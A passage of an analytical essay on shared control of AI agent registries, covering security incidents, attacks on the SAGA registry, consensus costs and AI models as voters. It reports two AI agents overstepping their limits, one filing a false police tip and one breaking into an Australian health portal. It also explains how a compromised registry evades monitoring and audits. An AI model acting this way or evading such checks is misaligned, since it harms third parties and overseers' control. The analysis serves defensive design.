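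A physical safeguard may also have failed because keys were left active for convenience. The signing keys were stored in a separate device, and someone had to insert a smartcard to activate them. But some servers automatically signed new lists of revoked certificates, so their keys must have been active, and the intruder could have used them too. For one set of certificate authorities, used for shop payments, the smartcard had reportedly stayed in a vault throughout, so even an intruder who controlled that server couldn't have issued certificates with those keys.

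DigiNotar was one of hundreds of certificate authorities, and browsers at the time accepted a certificate for almost any website from any of them. The system didn't require several authorities to approve a certificate, so an attacker could target the weakest one, which made forgery easier than under a single operator. Certificate Transparency later made false certificates easier to spot, but one authority can still issue them.

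Removing DigiNotar was slow because so many people relied on it. The Dutch government withdrew its trust on 3 September, and most browser makers that hadn't already done so followed. But the government's own DigiNotar certificates weren't revoked until 28 September, eight days after a court declared the company bankrupt. *Operation Black Tulip*, a paper from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, criticises DigiNotar for not reporting the attack immediately to customers or the authorities. The company had known about false certificates for 40 days when the Gmail user posted the warning.

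### CrowdStrike

CrowdStrike sells security software that many large organisations run on their Windows computers, and it regularly sends those computers information about new kinds of attack. It sent one such update at 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). The update made the software read beyond the data it had received, which crashed Windows. Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update* reports that the company had relied on tests from March. CrowdStrike withdrew the update at 05:27, but more than eight million computers crashed, an average of over 100,000 for each minute the update was available.

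Withdrawing CrowdStrike's faulty update protected only the computers that hadn't yet received it. Many that had received it crashed each time they started, before they could download a fix, so people had to repair them by hand. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) reports that over 97% of the usual number of Windows machines were online by 24 July and about 99% by 29 July.

The case partly supports the argument that central control is fast. One company found and withdrew a bad update in 78 minutes, which a committee might have struggled to do, but by then the same central control had already spread the damage quickly.

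Requiring five signatures on CrowdStrike's update would have prevented the crash only if the signers had tested the update on their own computers. A simpler safeguard, which needs no shared authority, is to release an update to a small share of computers first. If CrowdStrike had sent its update to 1% of the affected computers and waited, about 80,000 would have crashed instead of eight million. But when an update protects against a real attack, a staged release means the other 99% get that protection later.

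### Two AI agents

On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, an AI model made by Anthropic, sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. Anthropic had instructed it to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description near the scene. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* reports that the instructions forbade logging in, buying things, entering personal data and submitting anything destructive, but didn't forbid submitting forms.

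The website marked the tip as spam, so it never reached detectives. Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, stopped the automated test and told the police on 7 October. In Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip*, the police call the delay unacceptable. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the impact of this and similar cases as minimal. That is fair for the tip, but the website's filter stopped it, not Anthropic.

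The second incident was more serious. OpenAI had asked an experimental model, which lacked the full safeguards of its public products, to research spending on skin medicines in the Australian state of Victoria. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents tabled in parliament to trace what followed. After failing to get non-public data from one agency, the model broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, on 19 June Australian time. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after a review of billions of past runs. It emailed Services Australia, which runs the portal, on 10 September.

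Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* explains that OpenAI's email went to a public mailbox that staff checked once a day. They opened it almost 36 hours later, and the prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after OpenAI sent it. Services Australia hadn't detected the intrusion on its own, and Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the government's investigation would examine why.

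Services Australia also had to rely on OpenAI for an account of what had happened, and that account changed. In its first email, OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had accessed credentials. Its later statement, which IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reproduces at length, lists credentials among the things the model retrieved. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had accessed patients' records. OpenAI apologises in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and accepts that it should have handled its response better.

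Both developers had full power to stop their agents but didn't know what the agents were doing. Sharing the off switch among seven organisations wouldn't have fixed this, because they would have had nothing to vote on until somebody reported the problem. Independent monitoring might have helped, and so would a legal deadline for reports. Under a 15-day limit like the one in the AI Kill Switch Act, if it applied to such incidents and ran from discovery, Anthropic's report after nine days would have been on time, but OpenAI's, after 29 days or more, would have been late.

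### Five keys, one company

Ronin is a blockchain built for the online game Axie Infinity. Players who wanted to use money from Ethereum deposited it in a bridge, a system that holds coins on one blockchain and issues matching ones on another. The bridge released the original coins when five of nine validators signed. (A validator is a member that checks and approves transactions.)

Sky Mavis, the company behind the game, ran four of the nine validators. In November 2021, when Sky Mavis was struggling with a rush of new players, the organisation that ran a fifth validator let the company sign on its behalf. The arrangement ended in December, but nobody withdrew the permission. In March 2022 attackers broke into Sky Mavis and used its four keys and the leftover permission to take 173,600 ether and 25.5 million dollar-linked coins. Nobody noticed for six days, until a user couldn't withdraw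 money. The FBI attributed the theft to North Korean hackers.

If nine separate organisations each had a 5% chance of being compromised, attackers would have about a 0.003% chance of collecting five signatures. Because five signatures were available inside one company, the chance was at least that company's own 5%, about 1,500 times higher. A register that counts keys instead of the organisations able to use them will not show this risk, and a temporary permission can quickly change how many signatures one organisation can provide.

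Sky Mavis responded by raising the quorum to eight of nine and recruiting more validators. A quorum of eight lets any two members block a withdrawal. The higher quorum also didn't protect the bridge from mistakes in its own code. In August 2024 an upgrade skipped a step and left the required number of votes at zero, so the bridge released about $12 million without valid approval. The people who took the money returned it for a reward.

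### Honest signers and a false screen

Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange, kept much of its customers' ether in a wallet that needed several people's signatures. In February 2025 the signers approved what looked like a routine transfer but was actually a change that gave attackers control of the wallet. The signers were using a web page run by a supplier called Safe. The attackers had compromised one of Safe's developers and altered the page to mislead Bybit's signers specifically. They took about 400,000 ether, and the FBI again blamed North Korea.

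None of the signers was dishonest and nobody stole their keys. Each had a separate signing device, but those devices showed the transaction in a form that was hard to check, so the signers relied on the web page. A larger quorum would have added more people relying on the same false page. The seven organisations that keep the register of agents would be just as exposed if they all read the evidence against the purchasing agent through one supplier's software. At least some of them would need to use a separate program to decode what they are signing.

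Bybit noticed the theft the same day but couldn't undo it. It borrowed and bought enough ether within days to cover customers' deposits, so the exchange bore the loss. By April, other companies had frozen less than 4% of the stolen money, according to Bybit's chief executive. Some people asked for Ethereum to be restored to its state before the theft, but its developers explained that this wasn't practical because too many later transactions depended on those that would be erased.

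### Networks that their operators stopped

Two other blockchains did intervene. In October 2022 an attacker exploited a flaw in a bridge connected to BNB Chain, a network started by the exchange Binance, and created two million BNB coins worth about $570 million. The project's team contacted the validators one by one and asked them to stop. There were only 26 active validators, out of 44 in total, and they halted the whole network about four hours after the first false withdrawal. By then the attacker had moved roughly $100 million to other blockchains. The halt also locked out every other user until the next morning, when the network restarted with software that blocked the attacker's accounts.

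In May 2025 a thief used a flaw in the code of Cetus, an exchange on the Sui blockchain, to take about $223 million, and moved about $60 million of it to Ethereum. Just over two hours after the theft began, Sui's validators started refusing transactions from the thief's accounts, which trapped the remaining $162 million while the rest of the network kept running.

A transaction on Sui needs approval from validators with more than two-thirds of the stake, so validators with just over a third can freeze an account by ignoring its transactions. Taking the money back required much wider support. In a vote of validators and other holders of stake, about 91% of the stake backed adopting software that moved the coins without the thief's signature. The two thresholds resemble those suggested for the seven organisations' emergency stops and restarts.

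Both cases weaken the claim that shared control is always too slow for emergencies. They also show that operators can seize anyone's property, not only a thief's, if enough of them act together. A government could freeze a critic's account by persuading or compelling the same operators.

Over a hundred validators might each conclude that stopping a thief is right, so quick agreement doesn't prove that one party is in charge. Whether they could have refused matters more. If one company writes the software, circulates the list of accounts to block and influences the validators' income, pressure on that company may be enough to control most of the votes.

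### Validators and their software

Power over the largest blockchains is concentrated too. Ethereum had around a million validator accounts in late 2025, but one service, Lido, handled about a quarter of the stake. Lido spreads its accounts among dozens of companies, so a hacker who broke into one company couldn't seize them all, but the accounts all depend on Lido's rules and code. In Bitcoin, two groups of miners, Foundry and AntPool, produced close to half of the blocks in 2025. Miners can leave a group that misbehaves, but that takes time.

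Software is often even more concentrated. Sui's validators all ran a program from one company, Mysten Labs, and in November 2024 a bug in it crashed every validator and stopped the network for more than two hours. Ethereum has several independent programs for voting. On 4 December 2025 a bug in one of them, Prysm, overloaded the machines that used it. Participation fell to about 75% of the stake, but Ethereum needs only two-thirds to make decisions final, so the network carried on. Just over half of the network used another program, Lighthouse, and the same bug there would have stopped Ethereum from finalising anything until operators fixed it or switched programs.

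The seven organisations need at least four programs that don't share flaws, with no more than two organisations running each, so that a flaw in one program compromises at most two organisations. Ethereum had hundreds of billions of dollars at stake and years of campaigning for variety, but more than half of its voting machines still ran the same program.

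## What does shared authority cost in speed and secrecy?

Even when shared control works as intended, its members have to exchange votes before each decision, and each usually keeps a copy of the records. Laws and colleagues provide the most detailed measurements of these drawbacks in a network of AI agents. They attacked SAGA, a registry with a single operator, and then compared four ways to protect it.

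### How SAGA works

Syros, Suri and colleagues (2025), in *SAGA*, designed the system so that agents need its operator, the Provider, to make contact, but not for the messages that follow. The furniture maker's purchasing agent would order timber like this:

1. The furniture maker and the supplier each prove their identity to the Provider through an outside service and register their agents. The supplier also gives the Provider a batch of one-time keys and a contact policy, which might let the purchasing agent make contact ten times.
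2. The purchasing agent asks the Provider for the sales agent's details. The Provider checks the policy, hands over the address and a single one-time key, and reduces the remaining allowance by one.
3. The purchasing agent uses the key to contact the sales agent, which issues it an access token. The token expires at a set time or after a set number of requests.
4. The two agents deal with each other directly, and the purchasing agent attaches the token to every request. When the token runs out, it goes back to the Provider for another key.

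SAGA blocked seven of the eight kinds of attack by malicious agents that Syros and colleagues tested. In the eighth, the attacker held a valid token but could do only what the token allowed. However, the researchers assumed that the Provider would follow the rules, even if it tried to learn who contacted whom.

### What a compromised Provider can do

Laws and colleagues dropped that assumption. They let an attacker control the software that handles requests, the software that checks contact policies, or the database, and carried out 16 successful attacks. These fall into six classes:

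| Harm | Attacks | Example | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest owners can't join | 2 | The Provider confirms a registration but discards it | Owners may stay locked out, because each person can have only one account |
| Unidentified owners get in | 1 | The Provider skips the identity check | Every owner may have to prove their identity again |
| Private data leaks | 2 | The Provider copies email addresses and passwords | Nobody can recall the data |
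| Owners can't manage their agents | 2 | The Provider confirms a revocation but discards it | Owners regain control, but any harm their agents did remains |
| Agents make forbidden contact | 4 | The Provider ignores a policy or hands out extra keys | The policy works again, but any harm to the target remains |
| Agents can't make permitted contact | 5 | The Provider deletes an agent's one-time keys | Contact resumes, but missed work may be lost |

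If attackers register an owner without tying it to a real identity and then override the supplier's contact policy, they can place false orders that nobody can trace to a person.

### Four remedies

SAGA-BFT uses Byzantine consensus among replicas, so compromised replicas can't alter a record or suppress a revocation if they make up less than a third of the total, the usual limit for this kind of consensus. Of the four remedies, only this one prevents tampering throughout the registry. Monitoring and auditing detect tampering only after it has begun, and staff then reinstall the compromised part from a clean copy.

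SAGA-MON relies on monitoring by whoever runs the cloud service or the agent system. A separate program, the verifier, compares the requests and replies passing through the Provider with changes in the database. Suppose the furniture maker asks to revoke its agent and receives a confirmation. If the matching change doesn't reach the database within 100 milliseconds, the verifier raises an alarm. It also looks for changes that nobody requested and contact decisions that break an owner's policy.

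In SAGA-AUD, owners send the Provider test requests whose correct answers they already know. They try to register with invalid credentials, which the Provider should refuse. They revoke a test agent and then try to contact it. They also create two pairs of agents, one whose policies forbid contact and one whose policies allow it, and check that the Provider handles both correctly.

SAGA-HYB splits the registry into sections called shards. It assigns agents with sensitive work to a shard protected by consensus, and the rest to shards that are monitored or protected only against crashes.

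| Version | Contact requests handled, compared with SAGA | Delay from the Provider |
|---|---|---|
| SAGA | 100% | 0.32 seconds |
| SAGA-MON | About 95% | Under 0.34 seconds |
| SAGA-AUD | About 85% | Under 0.34 seconds |
| SAGA-BFT | About 1% | 2.45 seconds |
| SAGA-HYB, with consensus on one shard in ten | Depends on how much traffic needs consensus | 0.63 seconds on average |

The average for SAGA-HYB combines agents on the nine monitored shards, which would wait about 0.4 seconds, with those on the protected shard, which would wait about 2.5 seconds. If the protected shard can handle only 1% as many requests as the others, it suits agents that seldom need the Provider. Splitting the registry also limits the damage from a break-in, since an attacker who compromises one of ten equal shards reaches only a tenth of the records. But a router directs every request to its shard, and a compromised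 router might send sensitive requests to the wrong one.

### Why a task can stay quick when capacity collapses

Laws and colleagues timed agents as they worked together to schedule a meeting, submit an expense report and write a blog post. Running the AI models took 8.3, 18.6 and 34.3 seconds, respectively, and messages between the agents took less than a second in each case. Switching from SAGA to SAGA-BFT added 2.1 seconds, which made the three tasks about 23%, 11% and 6% longer. This consensus delay would matter more with faster models, and would more than double the total time if the model needed only one second to schedule the meeting.

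Those figures describe one task on a registry with capacity to spare, but capacity matters when many agents ask at once. Suppose the ordinary registry can handle 1,000 contact requests a second and the protected one can handle ten. If 20 arrive each second, the ordinary registry is almost idle, while the protected one falls behind by ten requests every second. After a minute, 600 requests are waiting, and the newest will wait another minute.

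Tendermint, the consensus protocol underneath SAGA-BFT's database, showed the same pattern in a test reported in *Soteria* (2020). When 500 transactions a second were arriving, four machines handled about 490 a second, with a delay of five seconds. As the arrival rate rose, the machines completed fewer transactions a second and the delays grew rapidly.

Consensus adds especially high overhead to SAGA because every new contact changes the registry. The Provider has to remove a one-time key and reduce an allowance, so what looks like a simple lookup needs a vote. Longer-lived tokens reduce the number of votes. If a million agents each make 100 requests a day, the Provider receives about 116 contact requests a second when a token covers ten requests, and about 12 when it covers 100. But Syros and colleagues point out that longer-lived tokens also let a compromised agent do more before it needs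 the Provider again.

Decisions about membership are much rarer. If owners admitted, updated or revoked each of those million agents a total of ten times a year, the registry would make one such decision about every three seconds. Even a slow consensus system could probably keep up, as long as agents didn't also need a vote for each contact.

### Is the 99% loss unavoidable?

Laws and colleagues measured the 1% figure with all the replicas on one 16-core machine, where they competed for the same processors. The test used one consensus database, BigchainDB, and replicated only that database, although the full design also replicates the software that handles requests and checks policies. A complete SAGA-BFT could therefore be slower than the version they measured, though running the replicas on separate machines might make it faster.

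In tests, going from four replicas to seven (one for each organisation that keeps the register), and then to ten, reduced capacity only slightly. But the 2.45-second delay is for database replicas on a shared local network, which independent organisations wouldn't have. Distance may not add much to the delay, since Tendermint reached decisions in two seconds across 16 cloud regions.

Other databases lose far less capacity. Suri-Payer, Giridharan and colleagues (2025), in *Pesto*, compared several on a standard test that simulates a wholesaler's orders and payments. An ordinary database on one machine completed 1,777 transactions a second. With conventional Byzantine consensus added, the same database completed 758 or 785, depending on the protocol, which is more than 40% of the original rate. Their own design, Pesto, completed 1,784.

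Pesto is faster because it doesn't put every transaction in a single order. If two suppliers change the policies of two unrelated agents, the order of the changes doesn't matter, so replicas can process them in parallel. Replicas coordinate only when transactions might conflict. They also share the work of answering simple lookups, which helps explain how Pesto kept up with an unreplicated database. On two other tests with fewer simple lookups, Pesto handled about half as many transactions as Postgres, a widely used database, did on one machine.

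Pesto needs more replicas to reach this speed. It takes 5*f* + 1 to tolerate *f* compromised ones, compared with 3*f* + 1 for conventional consensus. The extra replicas ensure that compromised participants alone can't decide the outcome of anyone's transaction. Seven organisations running Pesto could tolerate only one compromised member, and would need four more organisations to tolerate two.

Fast databases can also record false updates. Li, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sintr* that in designs such as Pesto, separate servers compute each update and the replicas check only that it doesn't conflict with others. A compromised server can therefore submit a false update that every honest replica will record. Replicating only SAGA's database would leave the same weakness. Nine of the 16 attacks came from the software in front of the database, which could, for example, weaken an agent's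 contact policy before sending it to be stored.

Sintr closes this gap by having other servers repeat the calculation and sign the result. Important records can require more signatures than routine ones, so revoking an agent might need five and changing its display name only one. On standard tests, these checks reduced capacity by 3% to 16% and increased delays by 3% to 21%. The effect was larger for very short transactions, which are probably closer to a registry's. For those, one extra signature reduced capacity by 15% and increased the delay by a third, and each further signature reduced capacity by another 8% or 9%. Li and colleagues ran the tests on machines only 0.15 milliseconds apart, so the results reflect the computing the checks require but very little of the delay that distance would add.

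Other work also suggests that consensus doesn't have to be prohibitively slow. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Swarms for Autonomous Grid Security in Industrial IoT* (2026) tested agents that watch industrial equipment for attacks. Voting increased their response time from 0.62 to 0.85 milliseconds and their accuracy from 88.7% to 98.8%. But the compromised agents in the paper's resilience test voted at random, and attackers who coordinated their votes could do more damage.

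Newer protocols suit large groups better. According to *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (2026), the number of messages in HotStuff and its variants grows in proportion to the size of the group, not to the square of its size. The saving is small in a small group. In the Pesto comparison, which used four replicas, HotStuff was the slower of the two conventional protocols. It needs seven message steps per decision, while the other needs three.

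An attacker can also slow a consensus system without compromising enough members to control it. *Ambulance* (Giridharan, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) attributes this mainly to the timers that determine when members replace a leader. Short timers make members waste effort replacing leaders that are merely slow, while long timers keep everyone waiting for a leader that may have failed. Average speeds measured on a healthy system are therefore a poor guide to how long an emergency revocation would take during an attack.

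### How long tampering can go unnoticed

Monitoring and auditing avoid most of the cost of consensus, but give an attacker some time to act. For auditing, Laws and colleagues calculate how much. Suppose a compromised Provider tampers with a random share α of requests, and a check notices tampering with probability *q*. Each check then catches the Provider with probability α*q*. If owners make *m* checks in a cycle, the chance that all of them miss is (1 − α*q*)^*m*. With a new cycle every δ seconds, the expected time to detection is:

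δ / (1 − (1 − α*q*)^*m*)

In the researchers' test, a cycle lasted 15 seconds and had four checks. They didn't simulate any skipped identity checks, so only three of the four could find anything. Assuming that those three always notice tampering (*q* = 1), the formula gives:

| Share of requests attacked | Expected time to detection | Time for a 99% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 23 seconds | 75 seconds |
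| 1% | 8 minutes | 38 minutes |
| 0.1% | 83 minutes | 6.4 hours |

An attacker who tampers with a smaller share of requests can stay hidden for longer but gains little from it. If the registry handles 100 requests a second, an attacker who tampers with 30% of them alters about 680 on average before being detected, while one who tampers with 0.1% alters about 500. Hiding for longer mainly helps an attacker who is waiting for one valuable request.

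The Provider can evade audits much more effectively by choosing its targets than by attacking less often. The formula assumes that the Provider tampers with audit requests as often as with any others. If the Provider suppresses only the furniture maker's revocation, it will pass every other owner's audit. The furniture maker can check for itself by having another agent try to reach the revoked one, but the Provider may recognise that agent and block it while still letting suppliers through to the revoked agent.

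Auditors therefore have to look like ordinary customers. Laws and colleagues recommend that they use the same software, similar network connections and realistic, irregular timing. This may be difficult, because few ordinary owners register an agent only to revoke it, and fewer do so repeatedly. The disguise also requires extra traffic, and audits made up a quarter of everything the registry handled in the speed tests.

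The verifier sees all the traffic, so monitoring doesn't depend on disguise. Laws and colleagues tested it against a Provider that tampered with 30% of requests, and it caught every attack after a brief delay. It might still miss a skipped identity check, since the request, the reply and the new record could all match. An audit with invalid credentials could catch that, so the two methods work better together.

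Somebody has to protect the verifier from attackers and give it a complete record of the traffic and an accurate view of the database. An intruder who controlled both the Provider and the verifier could tamper freely. If several organisations each ran a verifier, one honest verifier would be enough to report tampering. Another option is to publish evidence for outsiders to check. In *A Scalable Trust Discovery Architecture for the Internet of Agents* (2026), the registry writes evidence of each registration to a transparency log. *InterSAGE* (2026) lets its users run its registry as a central service, as a federation or on a shared ledger.

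### More copies, more readers

None of the four remedies stops a compromised replica from leaking what it stores. Monitoring even increases the exposure, because the verifier must read decrypted traffic, which can include the passwords owners send to the Provider. If seven organisations each ran a verifier, all seven would have access to those passwords.

Some leaks also help an attacker get around the rules. One of the 16 attacks used a compromised database to copy an agent's address and all its unused one-time keys. With these, a malicious agent could later try to contact that agent without asking the Provider for permission. Honest replicas could outvote any attempt to alter the keys but couldn't stop one compromised replica from copying them.

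The registry could hold fewer secrets. SAGA's database stores only a hash of each password, and the database attack on private data obtained only email addresses, but the login software receives the actual passwords. Owners already have private signing keys, so they could log in by signing a fresh random number instead. The Provider would then never receive a password that an attacker could try on other services.

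Sharing authority makes business relationships harder to hide. The Provider sees which agents ask to contact each other and how often, though their messages don't pass through it. With a single operator, only one company has this information, but if seven organisations vote on every contact, all seven have it, and some may be competitors of the firms concerned. A trade association could notice that the furniture maker had begun talking to a new timber supplier before either firm announced a deal. Longer-lived tokens would reveal less about how often the two firms deal with each other, but every member would still see the first contact.

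## Can AI models themselves serve as the voters?

The seven organisations could let AI models cast their votes. A model can read a supplier's evidence in seconds at any hour, so nobody would have to wait for five people to respond. But the guarantees of Byzantine consensus apply to replicas that run fixed code. A model that exercises judgement may answer the same question differently each time, and different models tend to make the same mistakes.

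### Fixed code and judgement

When replicas run code to check whether a revocation carries a valid signature, every honest replica gets the same result. Designers can therefore prove what honest replicas will do and treat any that behave differently as compromised. But nobody can write such an exact specification for deciding whether evidence is convincing. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) tested each model five times on each of 756 scenarios from economic games, at a setting that allows some randomness. GPT-5 gave the same answer all five times in 61% of scenarios, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 93%.

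Inconsistent answers can stall a vote. If two compromised organisations refuse to sign the purchasing agent's expulsion, all five honest ones must vote for it. If each honest organisation's model recognises good evidence 95% of the time, independently of the others, all five will recognise it only 77% of the time.

Each organisation can run its model once, sign the verdict and submit it to ordinary consensus software. The replicas then only have to agree on which verdicts they received, without reproducing any model's answer. This protects the count, but the verdicts may still be wrong. Some designs instead have the models reach agreement by exchanging messages, and several experiments have tested how well that works.

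### Agreeing on a number

Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Can AI Agents Agree?*, gave each agent a random starting number between 0 and 50 and no reason to prefer any number. In each round, every agent sent all the others a proposal and a short justification, then voted on whether to stop. The game ended when two-thirds voted to stop, or after 50 rounds. The group succeeded if all the honest agents held the same number and at least one of them had started with it.

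With no adversaries, ordinary software could agree on a number in one exchange by having every agent adopt the lowest one. Groups of Qwen3 models succeeded in only 41.6% of 600 runs, and the rate fell from 46.6% with four agents to 33.3% with 16. Most failed runs ended without agreement, and groups seldom settled on a wrong number.

The larger model succeeded in 67.4% of runs and the smaller in 15.8%. Mentioning in the instructions that some agents might be malicious lowered the larger model's success rate from 75.4% to 59.1%, although every agent was honest. A register of agents could hardly omit that warning. Agents that really were malicious lowered the success rate further, again mainly by causing stalemates, even though the rules stopped them from telling different agents different things.

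Anand and Pappas found their failures to agree in a similar game with 15 honest agents, all using a small Llama model. Two adversaries were often enough to prevent agreement, although in theory the group could tolerate seven. With six adversaries, every game failed, whether it lasted 10, 20 or 30 rounds.

They then added a filter, ordinary software that screens the proposals before the model sees them. If there are at most *B* adversaries, the filter discards the *B* lowest and *B* highest numbers. If a remaining number were higher than every honest one, it and the *B* discarded numbers above it would all have come from adversaries. That would require *B* + 1 adversaries, which is more than there are. The same reasoning shows that no remaining number can be lower than every honest one. With the filter, groups agreed in about 100% of games.

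The filter doesn't have to be set to the exact number of adversaries. When Anand and Pappas set it to allow for six, groups agreed in every game with none, two or four adversaries present. Without the filter, the groups agreed in 60%, 30% and 20% of games, respectively.

However, these adversaries always proposed numbers near 0 or 50, which the filter is designed to remove. A cleverer adversary could choose numbers within the honest range. The method also works only for quantities, such as an agent's spending limit. In a yes-or-no vote on expulsion, discarding two votes from each side leaves the majority unchanged.

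### Tests on frontier models

The models in both studies were far weaker than the best ones available in late 2026. *Drivers of LLM Consensus Formation Under Competing Incentives* (Jones, Edwards and Hoffmann, 2026) included a stronger model, ChatGPT 5.6-sol, in a harder game. Each of 36 agents chose red or blue and could see only its neighbours' choices. Half the agents would earn £0.20 if everyone chose red and £0.15 if everyone chose blue, and the other half had the opposite payoffs. No agent earned anything unless all 36 chose the same colour within 50 rounds.

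ChatGPT reached agreement in 71% of its 180 games, while six older open models did so in 7.6% of 2,160. The open models reached agreement only when each message went to the whole network, an advantage ChatGPT never had. In comparable experiments, groups of people succeeded in 18% to 95% of games, depending on the conditions.

The shape of the network still mattered. When the agents formed nine tight groups of four with few links between them and couldn't send messages, ChatGPT failed every time. It succeeded in 86% of its other games. Jones and colleagues say it succeeded partly because it readily gave up its preferred colour and followed the majority of its neighbours. That could be a weakness, because an attacker who controlled most of an agent's neighbours could steer it. The study didn't test this, as it had no adversaries.

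*Measuring Consensus in AI Agent Networks* (Gao, 2026) tested a task closer to weighing evidence. Four agents estimated how many workers a business would need, and each knew one fact that the others didn't. The group's decision was the median of their estimates. A run counted as successful if the median was within one worker of the correct number and the agents' estimates were within one worker of each other. Groups of GPT-5.6 or Claude 5.5 models succeeded in 91.7% of runs when they explained their estimates, but in 3.3% when they exchanged numbers alone.

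In a second task with six agents, two agents held descriptions of the same contract in different units, and another contract had been cancelled. Success fell to 38.3%, even with explanations. Claude Sonnet 5.5 succeeded in all 40 of its runs and Claude Opus 5.5 in 38, but none of the three GPT-5.6 models succeeded in more than five. All the models ran at a low reasoning setting, so they might do better at a higher one. A register would face similar problems if two firms reported the same false order, or if a supplier withdrew a complaint.

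The median was accurate in 68.3% of runs on this task, far more often than the whole group agreed. Although nobody had asked the agents to agree, the fixed rule still produced a usable answer.

### Letting software pick the winner

Jo and Park (2025), in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents*, also rely on a fixed rule. In many consensus designs, members vote on one leader's proposal, and a mediocre proposal can win because it is merely acceptable. Their system, DecentLLMs, compares all the proposals at once:

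1. Several worker models answer the question separately.
2. Evaluator models score each answer from 0 to 20 on five criteria, such as whether it contradicts known facts.
3. Ordinary software combines the evaluators' scores using a geometric median, which is the point with the smallest total distance to all of them. A few absurd scores hardly move it.
4. The answer with the highest combined score wins.

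DecentLLMs answered 71 of 100 difficult questions correctly. Jo and Park estimate that a leader-based system would have answered 64 correctly with a two-thirds vote and 50 with a simple majority. They calculated those figures from assumptions about which answer would win, without running the votes. In a test with eight honest evaluators, DecentLLMs withstood six dishonest ones but failed with seven. It can tolerate almost half of its evaluators being dishonest, instead of the usual third, because it assumes that messages arrive within a known time. A decision took nearly four minutes on the researchers' machines, which is too slow for an emergency stop.

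The honest evaluators were less reliable than the method used to combine their scores. In an example Jo and Park describe in detail, one wrong answer received a combined score of 83 out of 100 and one correct answer only 56. The dishonest workers' answers were easy to mark down because they contained advertisements and altered numbers. A geometric median can limit the effect of a few dishonest evaluators, but it can't correct a mistake that most of the honest ones make.

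### How many independent voters?

Different models often make the same mistake. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions on a public leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with one-third if they had picked wrong answers at random. On another leaderboard, with 349 models, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when the models came from different companies.

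A yes-or-no vote has only one wrong answer, so the question is whether models go wrong on the same cases. The correlation between their errors, ρ, measures this. It is 0 if one model's errors reveal nothing about another's, and 1 if they always err together. If each of *N* voters' errors has variance σ², the variance of their average is:

(σ² / *N*) × (1 + (*N* − 1)ρ)

For independent voters, ρ is 0 and the variance is σ² divided by the number of voters. The effective number is the number of independent voters that would have the same variance as the real group:

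effective number = *N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)ρ)

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) reports an average correlation of 0.68 between copies of the same model and 0.40 between different models. Ten copies therefore count as about 1.4 independent voters, and ten different models as about 2.2. As the group grows, the effective number of voters approaches one divided by the correlation, so even a thousand copies would count as fewer than 1.5. When copies of one model bet on the answers to questions, a group of 40 was no more accurate than one copy alone.

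Better models don't solve the problem. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 which of two responses was better. The models were right about 92% of the time on average, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56, so three models from three companies counted as 1.4 independent voters.

Other tests directly measured how often a group of models is right, which the effective number doesn't show. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families how the sentences in each pair were related. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. Independent voters with the same accuracy would almost never all agree on a wrong answer. The models would probably do better on clearer cases, because Kohli deliberately included sentences that people disagree about and treated the majority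 view of 100 people as correct.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models scored 0.843 on multiple-choice questions, while the best single model scored 0.905. The models averaged about 0.75, so if their errors had been independent, the vote would have scored about 0.98. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but counting votes couldn't reveal which one. A vote may still be useful to an organisation that doesn't know which model is best, since the vote scored much higher than the average model.

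### Setting the threshold for a committee of models

Li and Hai (2026) collected 174,384 votes from 28 models for *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*. The models voted on whether evidence supported a claim, whether a solution or program was correct, and whether an answer was true. Asking one model three times and taking the majority was almost useless, because the model nearly always repeated its mistakes.

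Li and Hai treat each model's judgement as a mixture of something all the models share and something of its own. A larger group averages out only the second part. If each model is right with probability *p*, even an infinitely large majority vote is wrong with probability:

Φ(−Φ⁻¹(*p*) / √ρ)

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and ρ is the correlation between the models' underlying judgements, which is usually higher than the correlation between their errors. For open models from different families, ρ averaged about 0.6. If each model is right 80% of the time, an infinite committee with that correlation would be wrong about 14% of the time, compared with 20% for one model.

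The same calculation applies to the seven organisations. Suppose each uses a different model that gives the wrong verdict in 5% of cases.

| Wrong verdicts out of seven | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Three or more | 0.38% | 4.3% |
| Four or more | 0.02% | 2.3% |
| Five or more | 0.0006% | 1.2% |
| All seven | Under 0.0000001% | 0.18% |

If expulsion takes five votes, the models would wrongly expel 1.2% of the honest agents whose cases they considered. That is only about four times better than relying on one model. They would also fail to expel 4.3% of the agents that deserved it, because three wrong verdicts can block an expulsion. Requiring a unanimous vote would reduce wrongful expulsions to 0.18%, but any one mistaken model could then block the expulsion of a dangerous agent.

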